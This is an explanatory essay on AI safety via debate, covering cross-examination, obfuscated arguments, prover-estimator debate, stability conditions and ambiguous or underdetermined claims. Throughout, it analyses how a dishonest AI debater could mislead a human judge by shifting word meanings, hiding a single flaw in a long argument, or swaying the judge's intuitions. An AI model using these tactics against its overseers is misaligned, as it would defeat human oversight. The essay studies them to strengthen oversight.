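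Being predictable hurts an honest debater less, because it has only one meaning to defend. But in training, the same model plays both sides, so unstable behaviour on the dishonest side could affect how the honest side learns. Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several practical examples, but those debates were between people, so they can't reproduce this training problem. Barnes and colleagues also don't report how many debates used cross-examination or how often judges decided those debates correctly.

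## What happens when a claim's meaning is too long to write down?

One question settled whether "between 5 and 10" included the 5, because the phrase had only a few readings. Barnes and colleagues were more worried about concepts whose exact meaning was too long to state in an entire debate. A debater could then answer every question the judge had time to ask and still have more than one reading to choose from. The team studied this problem in a formal model, where it's possible to count the readings and prove what debate can do about them.

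### A computation too big to describe

The model uses a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that changes only a small part of its memory at each step. The machine runs for 2ⁿ steps, and the dishonest debater makes a false claim about its final state, meaning everything it holds at the end. If *n* is 40, the machine takes about 1.1 trillion steps, far too many for a judge to follow.

If the machine's states are short, debate can handle this by repeated halving, as in the count of primes. Alice gives the state at each midpoint until she and Bob disagree about a single step. Irving and colleagues require the state to be of polynomial size so that a debater can write it down. Barnes and colleagues ask what happens without that condition.

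Their rules allow 250 characters for an argument, or 2,000 bits at 8 bits a character, so there are at most 2²⁰⁰⁰ different arguments. But a memory of 10,000 bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states. If every state has a description, each description fits at least 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ states on average, a number with 2,409 digits. A more efficient encoding can make some descriptions more exact, but only by making others less exact.

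A debater could still spell out 10,000 bits over five arguments, so the model assumes that the state is longer than everything the judge reads in the debate. Real computers easily meet this condition. A laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory has a state of 64 billion bits.

A short phrase such as "the state after 2³⁹ steps" can specify a huge state exactly, but the judge can't read a single bit of the state from it. To settle a dispute about one bit, the debaters would have to trace it back through the memory cells that produced it, one step at a time, for up to half a trillion rounds. Repeatedly halving the computation is quick only because each round supplies a middle state that both halves share.

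### One question settles the first split

*A* is the starting state and *C* is the false final state. The judge can know both exactly if the machine starts with only the question in its memory and finishes with only the question and an answer. The dishonest debater describes a middle state, *B*, in words that fit a vast number of states.

The honest debater needs to think about only two states. Starting from *A*, the machine reaches exactly one middle state, *R*. Exactly one middle state, *S*, leads to *C*. (This second claim is true only if the machine never reaches the same state from two different ones. Ordinary computers do reach the same state from different ones whenever they overwrite something, but programmers can rewrite any program to avoid this, using some extra memory or time.) If *R* and *S* were the same, *A* would lead to *C* and the dishonest claim would be true, so they must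 differ in at least one bit.

Suppose that bit 7,042 is 0 in *R* and 1 in *S*. The honest debater asks for bit 7,042 of *B*:

- If the answer is 0, *B* can't be *S*, so it doesn't lead to *C*. The honest debater attacks the second half.
- If the answer is 1, *B* can't be *R*, so it doesn't follow from *A*. The honest debater attacks the first half.

Barnes and colleagues describe the same test with the two halves swapped. This must be a slip, because the honest debater would then attack a half that may be correct. Once the halves are swapped back, the argument works even though nearly all of *B* is still unknown.

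### The second split has no such question

Suppose the answer was 0, and the debate moves to the stretch from *B* to *C*. The dishonest debater describes a new middle state, *D*, and the honest debater attacks the part between *B* and *D*. Now neither *B* nor *D* is exact. Barnes and colleagues point out that exponentially many middle states may follow from some reading of *B*, and exponentially many may lead to some reading of *D*, even if none does both.

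Suppose a machine only moves bits around, so the number of 1s never changes. The description of the start fits every state with an even number of 1s, and the description of the end fits every state with an odd number. No permitted start leads to a permitted end, so there must be an error in the computation. It is in the second half if the middle state has an even number of 1s, and in the first half if it has an odd number. With a 10,000-bit memory, an honest debater could ask for 9,999 bits of the middle state and still not know which half to attack, because the last bit decides whether the number of 1s is even.

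For this machine, a better question is whether the middle state has an even number of 1s. It works because the machine follows a simple rule. For a more complicated computation, there may be no short question that separates the two groups of readings.

### Why better questions can't always help

A short argument in a footnote by Barnes and colleagues gives strong reason to think that no debater, however clever, can find the right question in every case.

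Suppose a whole debate, including every question and answer, takes up 2,000 bits. A computer could work out who wins with best play by trying every possible debate. It first runs the judge's procedure on one complete transcript. Then it backs up one move, tries the alternative, and keeps whichever result is better for the player whose move it was. It repeats this until it has worked back to the first move, as a program might do to solve noughts and crosses.

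The search covers 2²⁰⁰⁰ transcripts, so it would never finish in practice. But it has to store only the current transcript, a few notes about which alternatives it has tried, and whatever the judge's procedure needs, and it can reuse this memory for every transcript. So a computer with a polynomial amount of memory can solve any problem that debates of polynomial length can settle, which means all such problems are in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues had proved the converse, that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE.

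If the honest debater could always win an argument about a 2ⁿ-step computation, however much memory the computation used, then the result could be found using only a small amount of memory. Researchers believe that some of these computations need more. If they are right, no way of asking questions will let the honest debater win every time.

The search relies on both players seeing every move. *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes* (Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor, 1995) mentions the general result behind this, that PSPACE corresponds to two-player games of polynomial length with perfect information. With cross-examination, the players no longer have perfect information, because a saved copy of a debater doesn't know what happened after its own statement.

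### Committing to a list that nobody writes down

A small map shows what the copies add. Luxembourg, Belgium, France and Germany all border one another, so the map needs four colours if neighbours must differ. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that three are enough. If asked about France and Germany, the debater can answer "red" and "blue", which looks fine. The same answers look fine if the question is instead about Belgium and Luxembourg.

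Separate copies, each asked about one country, can't do this because they aren't told which other country is involved. They have to follow a colouring chosen in advance, and with only three colours, every colouring of these four countries gives two neighbours the same colour.

The same method works on a map with 2⁴⁰ countries, where a short rule determines which countries are neighbours but a full colouring would be far too long for the debate. For each country, the dishonest debater's copies will give some colour most often. If the map needs more than three colours, two neighbours must have the same most common colour. The honest debater finds such a pair, which takes only 80 bits to name, and asks ten copies about each of the two countries. Each copy gives its country's most common colour at least a third of the time, so the chance of getting matching answers to show the judge is above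 96%. If three colours are enough, a debater whose copies all answer from one correct colouring can't lose this way.

This puzzle belongs to NEXP, the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a proof that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Only the debater who says "yes" needs a colouring in mind, because the other wins by finding a place where that colouring fails.

Barnes and colleagues apply the idea to the Turing machine. Suppose, for every step and every bit of memory, the dishonest debater's copies give one particular value more than half the time. Together, these values form a list of the machine's exact states, which nobody has to write down. For a machine with 2⁴⁰ steps and a 10,000-bit memory, the list would fill about 1.4 million gigabytes.

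The honest debater plays as if the opponent had published this list. Since *C* is wrong, the list contains an incorrect step, and repeated halving leads the debate to it. A debater who knows the whole list could also name the bad step immediately, because a number up to 2⁴⁰ takes only 40 bits. The judge can read a single step because it involves few bits. If the dishonest debater states the values on the list, the judge sees that the machine couldn't have taken that step. If the dishonest debater changes one of the values, the honest debater asks copies from the start of the game about that bit. The chance that ten copies all fail to give the original value is less than 1 in 1,024.

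The earlier search through transcripts can't reproduce this game because it chooses answers separately in each line of play. France could be red when the next question is about Germany and blue when it is about Belgium. To prevent this, the computer would have to store the answer to every possible question, and that list is exponentially long.

Barnes and colleagues spell out only the case in which the copies favour one value for each bit. Copies that split evenly would soon contradict one another. The writeup links to a separate document, *Complexity theory of team games without secrets*, for the full proof. A commenter found this hard to parse and asked for the theorem in standard terms.

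In *Lecture 20*, a set of MIT course notes, Demaine and Heroor (2014) place games between teams whose members have private information in NEXP if the number of moves is bounded. A debater and its copies resemble such a team, which suggests that cross-examination won't take debate beyond NEXP.

### Other ways to handle a very long argument

A debater could also commit by writing everything down, as Alice does when the judge checks only the step that Bob disputes. *Debate is efficient with your time* calculates that for a computation with 2⁴⁰ operations, the judge then has to read only 43 bits: 40 to find the operation Bob named and 3 to check it. Alice, however, has to write about a trillion bits, and Bob can object to any of them. The paper confusingly calls this method "cross-examination" too, though nobody questions a copy. With saved copies, the opponent gets the same kind of commitment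 without Alice writing anything out.

A third possibility is to let messages contain pointers, which refer to texts of any length without reproducing them. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) uses them in a different training method, where a model learns to imitate a person who can consult the model. The person receives pointers to the parts of a machine's memory on either side of the cell in use, so they can carry out one step of the machine's computation without reading the rest of its memory. In theory, this method can solve every problem that a computer can solve, but it assumes that somebody can store texts of unlimited length and guarantee that the pointers lead to the right text.

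### Questioning suspects in separate rooms

The cross-examination result resembles an older theorem about proofs in which several provers try to convince a judge that a claim is true. The provers can agree on a story in advance but can't communicate during the questioning. *Lecture 26*, course notes from the University of Maryland, gives the formal conditions. The provers have unlimited computing power, while the judge works in polynomial time and can use random numbers. The provers can always convince the judge of a true claim, but no strategy convinces the judge of a false one more than half the time. Repeating the procedure 20 times reduces the chance that the judge accepts a false claim to less than one in a million.

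The class of problems that such proofs can settle is called MIP, and Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that MIP = NEXP. The difficult part of their proof is making a small error easy to find with random checks. Debate doesn't have this problem, because the honest debater can point to the error. On the huge map, dishonest provers might have a colouring that is wrong at only one border, and a judge who checked borders at random would find it less than once in a trillion attempts. The provers must therefore encode their answer using polynomials. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a small share of points, so an error at one border affects the encoding almost everywhere, and a random check is likely to find it.

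The older theorem protects the judge even when every prover is lying. Debate needs a good player on the honest side.

On the other hand, the polynomial method is a poor fit for human judgement. It replaces "true" and "false" with the numbers 1 and 0, then evaluates the judge's test at other numbers as well. A person can say whether study 14 has a clear flaw, but not what would follow if the answer were 5. If part of the judge's test is a black box that only accepts ordinary questions, the proof that MIP equals NEXP no longer works, but the argument for cross-examination still works because it only uses ordinary questions.

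### What the result assumes

The result for debate depends on several conditions, some of which are much less realistic than others:

1. Debaters have unlimited computing power. The honest debater has to find one error in an exponentially long list, and real debaters may be unable to.
2. Each debater knows everything the other knows.
3. The copies know nothing about the later debate, can't communicate, and can't guess from a question which answer would help.
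4. An honest debater's copies answer from one correct list and never slip.
5. The judge can check a single step reliably and treats a proven contradiction as decisive.
6. Both debaters play as well as possible.

The second condition requires the honest debater to know the colouring itself, not just how the dishonest debater tends to choose one. Suppose the dishonest debater picks a colouring at random and remembers it before the operators save any copies. All the copies will then agree, but the bad border could be almost anywhere, so an opponent who knows only how the debater tends to choose would have to guess.

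The last condition is also a problem because the game may have no equilibrium. In theory, an honest debater can beat any dishonest strategy it knows in full, but this result doesn't show that training will produce debaters who play this way.

People disagree about how far such results apply to real systems. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* notes that the results concern answers from an optimal model and don't imply that a person could verify those answers. A commenter on the post argued that nobody can build machines that play optimally on problems this hard, so safety arguments based on optimal play don't cover the systems people will train. Another replied that the results are analogies, because complexity classes describe how the work grows with the size of a problem, while people have fixed limits. A person can solve a small logic puzzle from a class that is very hard in general,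 but can't multiply a trillion numbers, which counts as easy in the theory.

The analogy also fits unclear wording poorly. In the Turing-machine model, a claim is ambiguous only because its exact meaning is too long to write down, so a debater can still ask a question with one meaning, such as "What is bit 7,042 of the middle state?", and get an answer with one meaning. "Displacement" has no numbered bits, so a debater has to ask what it means using other words, which may have several readings too. The NEXP result is therefore a reason to expect cross-examination to help with long, exact claims, but it gives much less support for using cross-examination on a phrase like "clear methodological flaw", which may have no exact meaning for the copies to share.

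The newer theory also does not yet include the method. Prover-estimator debate leaves out the counterarguments of the original game. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, lists as an open problem whether a better version could bring back counterarguments, and then cross-examination, while still protecting against obfuscated arguments. AISI also asks whether techniques from multi-prover proofs could help.

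## Can a debate settle what a claim means by recursing on it?

Debaters can already handle any disputed claim by making it the subject of the next round. They could do the same with a disputed meaning and hold a subdebate on what "displacement" meant in round one. Barnes and Christiano's rules would allow this, because debaters can ask whatever subquestions they like. But Barnes and Christiano didn't want debates to revolve around definitions, and they considered this problem mostly an artifact of their experimental setup. They don't report settling a meaning through a subdebate.

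A better subquestion than what the opponent meant is whether any single reading makes the whole argument work. If the debaters settle what the opponent meant in the last round, they can't go back to the premise that is false on that reading.

### Choosing the reading first

A debater who shifts meanings picks a reading after hearing which premise is under attack. This subquestion makes them pick one before.

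Suppose the honest debater asks, "Is there one reading of 'displacement' on which both premises are true?" The opponent must either say no, which concedes the argument, or say yes and name the reading. The honest debater then chooses which premise to attack. If the opponent says "displacement" means displacement by the ice alone, the honest debater attacks the step from more displacement to an overflowing tub.

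Nobody has to find out what the opponent originally meant. The question does little harm to an honest debater who used an ambiguous word, because they can say which meaning they intended and their argument still works. But when the opponent is the one being ambiguous, the honest debater must ask while both premises are still open, as with cross-examination.

### When a debate about meaning ends

A subdebate like this should be short if the disputed phrase has few readings and each takes fewer words to state than the original dispute. "Between 5 and 10" has four readings, depending on which endpoints it includes, and a debater can state any of them in a few symbols. The iceberg phrase has more than a dozen, but a debater can specify one with a few short choices.

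The recursion may never end if each definition raises new questions, as the written definition of displacement did. Suppose the debaters define a clear flaw in study 14 as one that "could" reverse the result, then define "could" as "with reasonable probability". After two rounds, they are arguing about what "reasonable" means.

The number of definitions a debate needs can grow quickly. Suppose each definition introduces, on average, *m* new words that also need defining. If *m* is below 1, settling one word takes an average of 1/(1 − *m*) definitions, which is two when *m* is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. If *m* is above 1, the process may never stop. This model assumes that new words arise at random, but a dishonest debater would choose wording that keeps *m* high.

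The honest debater might try to show that the remaining unclear words make no difference by claiming that study 14 has a clear flaw on every sensible reading of "reasonable", and challenging the opponent to name a reading on which it doesn't. This works for a study with a gross error, but a borderline study will have no clear flaw on some sensible readings.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

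Settling what a claim means helps only if the honest debater can then tell which premise is false. Barnes and Christiano found that debaters often can't, even when every word is clear.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A quick test can show that such a number isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a practical amount of time. The honest debater cites the test as evidence that the number has smaller factors, and gives a short proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and argues that there is no prime factor below *X* and none above it, so there is none at all. At least one of these two claims must be false, but Barnes and Christiano say the honest debater can't tell which.

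That isn't quite right for the first split, because one prime factor of RSA-2048 is below its square root and the other is above it. Wherever the opponent puts *X*, the honest debater can name a side of *X* that contains a factor. The example works if the dishonest debater looks only for the smaller prime and splits the range below the square root into two equally likely parts. The honest debater then has to guess. The chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024, and a debater who could reliably guess correctly until only one number remained would have factored RSA-2048.

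The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, saying that it contains a mistake but they don't know where. The judge sees two complicated arguments, each with an opponent who insists it is flawed. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this argument would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that it is much easier to find a mistake in a short proof than to factor a huge number. They were more worried about physics, where they believed they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they had studied. An expert might sense that an argument sets up the problem in a messy way, but this sense comes from having solved many problems, and the expert may be unable to justify it to a layperson.

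Their recipe for building these arguments is easiest to follow in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, choose some statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and claim two things:

1. A.
2. A implies F.

In logic, "A implies F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, exactly one of the two claims, A and "A implies F", is false, and which one depends on whether A is true. The debater can split each claim again with new statements and still have exactly one false claim. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 claims, so a judge who checks one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw.

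### What bounded debaters can prove

The theorems showing that debate can settle problems in PSPACE, and in NEXP with cross-examination, assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the same class they can settle by writing out their arguments in advance.

Recursion saves work when a debater knows which branch contains the flaw. If neither debater knows, someone has to check steps at random. Random checking works for a small argument, or for one that stays correct unless many of its steps are wrong. But the debaters could instead write out an argument that small in full and have a model trained to imitate a human look for mistakes. Barnes and Christiano think that many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither small nor robust enough for random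 checking to work.

The same limit can apply to debates about meaning. Asking a saved copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air takes little work, because the answer doesn't rest on a long argument. But suppose the dishonest debater claims that "support" has the same meaning throughout an argument that uses it a thousand times. A single shift in meaning makes the claim false, but checking one use at random would find that shift only 0.1% of the time. The shift may also be accidental, in which case the dishonest debater doesn't know where it is either. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong without being able to say whether a premise is false or a word changed meaning.

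A subdebate can settle what a claim means if one debater can state the meaning and the other can test it. But it gives no new way to find a single shift in meaning hidden in a very long argument.

### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a protocol in which the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, answers the question and defends the answer. Bob, the estimator, only gives probabilities. In the version that *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* now describes, a debate goes like this:

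1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
3. She splits the claim into subclaims.
4. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate continues from step 2 with Bob's probability for it.
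6. In the last round, human judgement on the final claim replaces step 4.

Alice earns points by catching Bob in an inconsistency. Her average score in round *k* is

*r*ᵏ × *s* × (*m* − *p*),

where *p* is the probability Bob gave the claim earlier and *m* is the probability that his new estimates imply for it. The value of *s* is +1 if Alice said *p* was too low, −1 if she said it was too high, and 0 if she accepted it. If Bob first says 0.9 and his estimates for the subclaims then imply 0.6, Alice gets 0.3*r*ᵏ for having said "too high" and loses the same amount for "too low". Bob's score is always the negative of hers. The rounds count down to zero and *r* is less than 1, so later rounds are worth more. Alice also gets a small reward at the start, which is larger the more probability Bob gives to her answer.

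If Alice is honest and Bob lies, Bob must eventually contradict himself or face the human verdict, and the points Alice wins then outweigh her earlier losses. If Alice obfuscates, Bob can admit that he doesn't know where the flaw is. Suppose she gives ten subclaims, exactly one of them false, and neither side can tell which. Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true and still reject the main claim, because he says they can't all be true. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob is off by only 0.1. If she does the same again in the next round, he is off by about 0.01, so she earns very little either way.

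By the main theorem, a suitable Bob always exists and needs only moderately more computing power than Alice, though how much more depends on the number of subclaims, *q*. The bound includes a factor of 2³𐞥, which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof's procedure for constructing Bob also takes far too much computation to run, so the theorem shows that a good strategy exists but not that training will find it.

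### Why the argument has to be stable

Prover-estimator debate can reject a correct argument if the argument's conclusion is too sensitive to errors in its subclaims. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* calls a step ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε.

| How the subclaims support the conclusion | ρ |
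|---|---|
| A majority is enough, and two thirds of the papers agree | 4 |
| A majority is enough, and 50 of 99 papers agree | 50 |
| All 20 steps of a proof must be correct | 20 |

In the last case, a 1% chance of error in each step can add up to a 20% chance that the proof fails. Bob can exploit this by doubting every step a little.

Sensitive arguments also take more debates to train on. The number needed before the scores give a useful signal is proportional to ρ raised to the number of levels. With five levels, that power is 1,024 when ρ is 4 and 3.2 million when ρ is 20. An argument that isn't stable enough loses even if it is correct, so instability makes the protocol less useful but doesn't help a dishonest debater.

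The original 2025 paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, such as the chance that the third subclaim is true given the first two. This led to an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects the error by using the separate probability of each subclaim.

### An ambiguous claim under these rules

The theorem assumes that human judgement gives one answer to each question. An invented example, not from the paper, shows how an ambiguous word can affect the scores.

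Alice defends a false claim Y with two subclaims, X and "X implies Y". If each has a 95% chance of being true, each fails at most 5% of the time, so both hold at least 90% of the time and Y has a probability of at least 0.90. But suppose X has two readings:

| Meaning of X | Probability of X | Probability of "X implies Y" | Guaranteed minimum for Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the judges' separate answers suggest | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
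| First reading throughout | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Second reading throughout | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 |

Neither reading guarantees anything about Y. But a judge who sees only one of the subclaims may choose the reading that makes it plausible, so 95% of judges may accept whichever subclaim they see.

Bob knows that Y is false. If he says so and stays consistent, his probabilities for the two subclaims can add up to at most 1. The judges' probabilities add up to 1.9, so Bob must differ from them by at least 0.45 on one subclaim, and Alice picks that one. If he instead matches the judges on both, he has to give Y a probability of at least 0.90.

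With one split and ρ = 2, Bob does best by accepting the false claim at 0.90. Alice then gets 0.225 points for lying, compared with 0.25 for a truthful answer. If X had only one meaning, Bob could keep her score for lying close to zero. The ambiguity removes nearly all of her incentive to tell the truth.

Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, noticed the same dilemma with biased judges. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Steiner imagined judges who always find gloomy claims improbable. Such judges needn't be consistent, so Alice can choose subclaims that force Bob to either disagree with the judges or contradict himself. Irving replied that a debate is a shortcut through a much larger computation, in which people judge every branch. Systematic bias can make the larger computation's answer wrong even without the shortcut.

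The same is true of shifting definitions, according to Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which sets out how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. They warn that a debater could make an invalid argument look valid by defining a term differently in different subclaims. People who judge only the final claims might miss this even after examining every branch, whereas examining every branch of an obfuscated argument would expose its flaw. Buhl and colleagues say cross-examination avoids the problem with definitions but prover-estimator debate doesn't, and they hope a future protocol can combine the two.

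Prover-estimator debate already uses one idea from cross-examination. In the last round, a copy of Alice that has seen none of the debate supplies the evidence, so she can't change it to suit the path the debate took. This doesn't determine how a judge reads the claim. A designer could perhaps treat the intended reading of each important word as part of the evidence, so that the copy would have to give the same reading on every path, but somebody would have to identify those words in advance.

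### Letting the opponent choose again

In the October 2026 protocol by Li and colleagues, Bob again chooses the subclaim. He first calculates the sensitivity of Alice's argument, ρ, and she loses if it is over the limit. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with more weight on those that matter most to the conclusion. He doesn't need to know which one is false. If Alice's answer to the original question is wrong, each round has at least a 1 in ρ chance of leading to another wrong answer.

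The guarantee is stronger than in prover-estimator debate. Honesty is each side's best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does. The prover-estimator result holds on average over many questions and requires Bob to adapt to Alice's strategy.

But the new protocol doesn't help with the ambiguous X. Bob picks each subclaim half the time. If X had one meaning, he would find a false subclaim at least half the time. With two readings, the judge rejects the subclaim only 5% of the time, whichever one Bob picks. Running the debate repeatedly won't distinguish the liar from an honest prover whose claims also convince 95% of judges.

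Li and colleagues prove that no protocol in their framework can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, and they doubt that anyone can "read the code" behind a person's judgement. A smaller change might help with ambiguity. If judges wrote down how they understood a claim along with their verdict, debaters could point out when two verdicts rest on different readings.

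*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes the second debater, because it may be unrealistic to assume two equally capable AI systems, one of them truthful. It instead develops proofs by a single system that still work when the computation consults human judgement. But without an opponent, nobody has an incentive to tell the judge about a second reading of the claim.

### The open problems that concern meaning

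In the ambiguous example, Bob can see that the two subclaims need different readings, but he has no way to say so. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists restoring counterarguments and cross-examination as an open problem. If researchers solved it, Bob could point out the mismatch in a counterargument, or use cross-examination to ask Alice which reading she means.

Another problem on the list arises at the start of an argument, when a debater often has to elaborate the question before presenting evidence, for example by deciding that "improves learning" means higher marks in final exams. If that interpretation is wrong, the rest of the argument could fail, however many good studies the debater cites. The theorems for prover-estimator debate assume that everyone, including Bob, already knows the answer to such steps, an assumption UK AISI calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary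 language.

Under the corrected definition of stability, a single step of this kind seems manageable. If a conclusion needs both the right elaboration and a two-thirds majority of papers, ρ rises only from 4 to 5, and the number of debates needed over five levels rises from 1,024 to 3,125. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob would pick the elaboration one time in five. But these figures assume that a judge can then tell whether the elaboration is correct, and picking it more often doesn't help if nobody has decided what counts as learning.

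UK AISI also suspects that deliberate mistakes in these steps do more damage than accidental ones, and wants to know whether a protocol that only has to prevent deliberate mistakes could work with less stability. Nobody has yet proved a theorem about this. Such a theorem would be valuable for dealing with unclear wording, because honest debaters often use ambiguous words by accident.

A debater can make an argument more stable by adding studies, but only if the studies' errors are independent. Errors from a loose reading of "support" are not independent, because the reading affects every paper at once. UK AISI asks how to tell in practice whether pieces of evidence are independent, and whether a debate could settle that question.

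### Barnes's reservations

Barnes, who described obfuscated arguments in 2020, was impressed by the technical work on prover-estimator debate but didn't think it should change many minds about whether such arguments are a problem. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, Barnes called the paper's title "a bit misleading" and said the protocol doesn't solve the original examples.

Jacob Pfau, then Irving's colleague at the institute, asked why, since the new result showed that a liar can't benefit from obfuscation. Barnes answered that a judge can always prevent that by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the hard part is accepting the honest arguments that look the same. Prover-estimator debate still rejects those if they aren't stable.

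Barnes saw two ways the problem might be manageable. First, obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, perhaps because honest debaters can usually find a compact argument with several independent lines of evidence. The debaters in the 2020 experiments may simply have used the wrong tactics. Second, somebody may design a protocol that recognises when debaters could find a flaw if there were one, as they could in the primality proof but not in the search for factors.

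Irving agreed with these points and said that the institute also wanted to build more datasets to reveal obfuscation. Barnes also objected that the stability condition, as defined in 2025, ruled out any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof. The corrected definition allows such arguments, but they require more resources with every step.

Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the protocol needs Bob to know what Alice knows, which is also an assumption behind cross-examination. This matters for ambiguity because a speaker usually knows better than anyone which reading they intended. Bob could look up Alice's intended reading if he can see her context or internal processing, provided she has settled on one.

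### Learning a meaning instead of defining it

Most of these proposals try to make a fuzzy notion precise and then use it in a protocol. In a comment on the 2025 research agenda of UK AISI's alignment team, Steiner argued that formalising first won't always work. Researchers can formalise a small notion if they take some background for granted. But a notion like "systematic human error" can expand to cover the whole alignment problem, since almost any error looks systematic in a detailed enough model. Steiner wants researchers to study how to bootstrap such concepts safely, or how to obtain them from other learned processes.

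The team replied by assuming less about the notion instead of defining it fully. Under the assumption that people are wrong on some small, unknown share of questions, a protocol could check whether errors on that share could reverse the answer, and report uncertainty if they could. The team acknowledged that this still requires a large assumption about people, but it is weaker than assuming that their errors are unbiased.

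The same approach might work for "clear methodological flaw". Researchers could ask people to judge a few hundred studies, then let debaters argue about which ones study 14 most resembles. If a small change in where people draw the line would reverse the result of the caffeine review, the protocol would report that the answer depends on what "clear" means. The debaters could still disagree about which resemblances matter, but they would be comparing actual studies and wouldn't need another definition.

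## What if the question itself has no single right reading?

Comparing a new case with familiar ones only works if people agree on which resemblances count. Suppose an animal has the genes of a cat but looks and behaves like a dog. Alice tells the judge it is a cat, and Bob says it is a dog. Both know everything about the animal, and neither has to lie. No further fact would show which of them is right, so the winner is whoever gets the judge to accept their definition.

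### The cat that looks like a dog

Irving and colleagues tried an easier version in 2018. They built a website where two people see a photo of a cat or a dog and argue about which animal it shows. The judge can't see the photo, but each debater may reveal one pixel. In their example, Alice, the honest debater, says the cat's green eye is at the centre of a thin rectangle she has drawn. Bob says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. The argument narrows until they disagree about a single pixel, and Alice reveals it. In informal games, the honest debater usually won.

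Revealing pixels doesn't help with the strange animal in the photo, because Bob doesn't need to lie about any of them. Alice can offer a genetic test and Bob can point to the animal's face, and each can accept the other's evidence. Alice might add that whales look like fish but aren't. Bob might answer that anyone who asked for a cat and got this animal would send it back.

Debate as a safety method depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute, but when a question has no single right reading, there is no lie to refute. Debaters can win only by making their own definition feel natural, so training would teach them to influence the judge's intuitions. Adding judges wouldn't help much. Irving and colleagues suggest that a majority vote might correct for one person's biases, but here it would only show which definition was more popular.

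### Too many good holidays

The holiday debate has the same problem once the factual questions are settled. Whether a passport can arrive in time is a factual question, and the answer may rule out Bali. But if both trips are possible, Alice's best strategy is to promote Alaska's wilderness and familiar language, and Bob's is to promote Bali's ancient culture and the chance to learn a new language.

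The traveller may sincerely conclude that they have always been an explorer after listening to Alice, or that they have always loved history after listening to Bob. The question has too many answers that the traveller would endorse at the end of a debate, and the one they endorse may depend on which debater was more persuasive.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) roughly defines human values as whatever causes people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". This definition excludes a choice the traveller would take back after learning about the passport. It gives less guidance if the traveller would choose Alaska after reflecting with Alice but Bali after reflecting with Bob.

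Some questions may seem to have no single right reading only because the person asking doesn't know the right theory. Someone who had never heard of integration might think there is no principled way to measure the area of a circle, and a good explanation would change their mind. Bob could similarly claim, perhaps correctly, to have a theory of enjoyment that makes Bali the right answer. But a judge who accepted his theory would be letting an AI system teach them how to think about their own wishes just before they decided whether that system should win.

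### Letting a debater say that the question is unclear

As a partial reply, Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can show that it is justified. Alice could say that Alaska and Bali are too dissimilar for anyone to choose between them with confidence. To beat this answer, Bob has to find an advantage of Bali that isn't offset by some advantage of Alaska that the judge considers incomparable to it. The debaters may also give the same answer, so neither has to defend a destination.

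This works well if a debater can demonstrate the ignorance. Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about who would win a long game, where the debaters have room for only 100 moves. Alice says that 100 moves won't settle it. They play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that Alice was wrong, and if he doesn't, she has made her point. The rules of the game determine the result, so it doesn't depend on the judge's tastes.

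Nobody can play out "too dissimilar to compare" in the same way, because it depends on how the judge feels about glaciers and beaches. If Alice expects Bob to win the argument about Bali, she can argue that the question is unclear, and Bob will reply that it is perfectly clear. The debaters then argue about whether the question has an answer, and they can influence the judge on that as easily as on the destination. Since most questions are somewhat unclear but not hopelessly so, both will have something true to say.

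Suppose Alice expects to win 40% of the time if she argues for a holiday in Alaska and 55% of the time if she says the question is unclear. She will say it is unclear, whether or not it is. Allowing this answer therefore makes debate more honest only if judges can tell whether a question is unclear more reliably than they can tell which holiday is better.

A judge could partly check Alice's claim by imagining a small discount. If the traveller can't decide because the two trips are equally good, taking £50 off the price of Bali should make them choose it. If they still can't decide, the trips may really be hard to compare, or the traveller may not know what they want. The judge needs to ask only one question, but the answer could still depend on what the debaters have just said.

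Irving and colleagues recognise that debate becomes useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can know anything. The people running the system would notice if debaters admitted ignorance too often, but might not notice the opposite problem. An overconfident debater may keep winning if the opponent can't convince the judge that the confidence is misplaced.

### Answering with a fact about the judge

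A debater could instead answer, "You could be convinced that either is a good choice." This is a claim about the traveller, so it can be true or false even if "Alaska is best" is neither.

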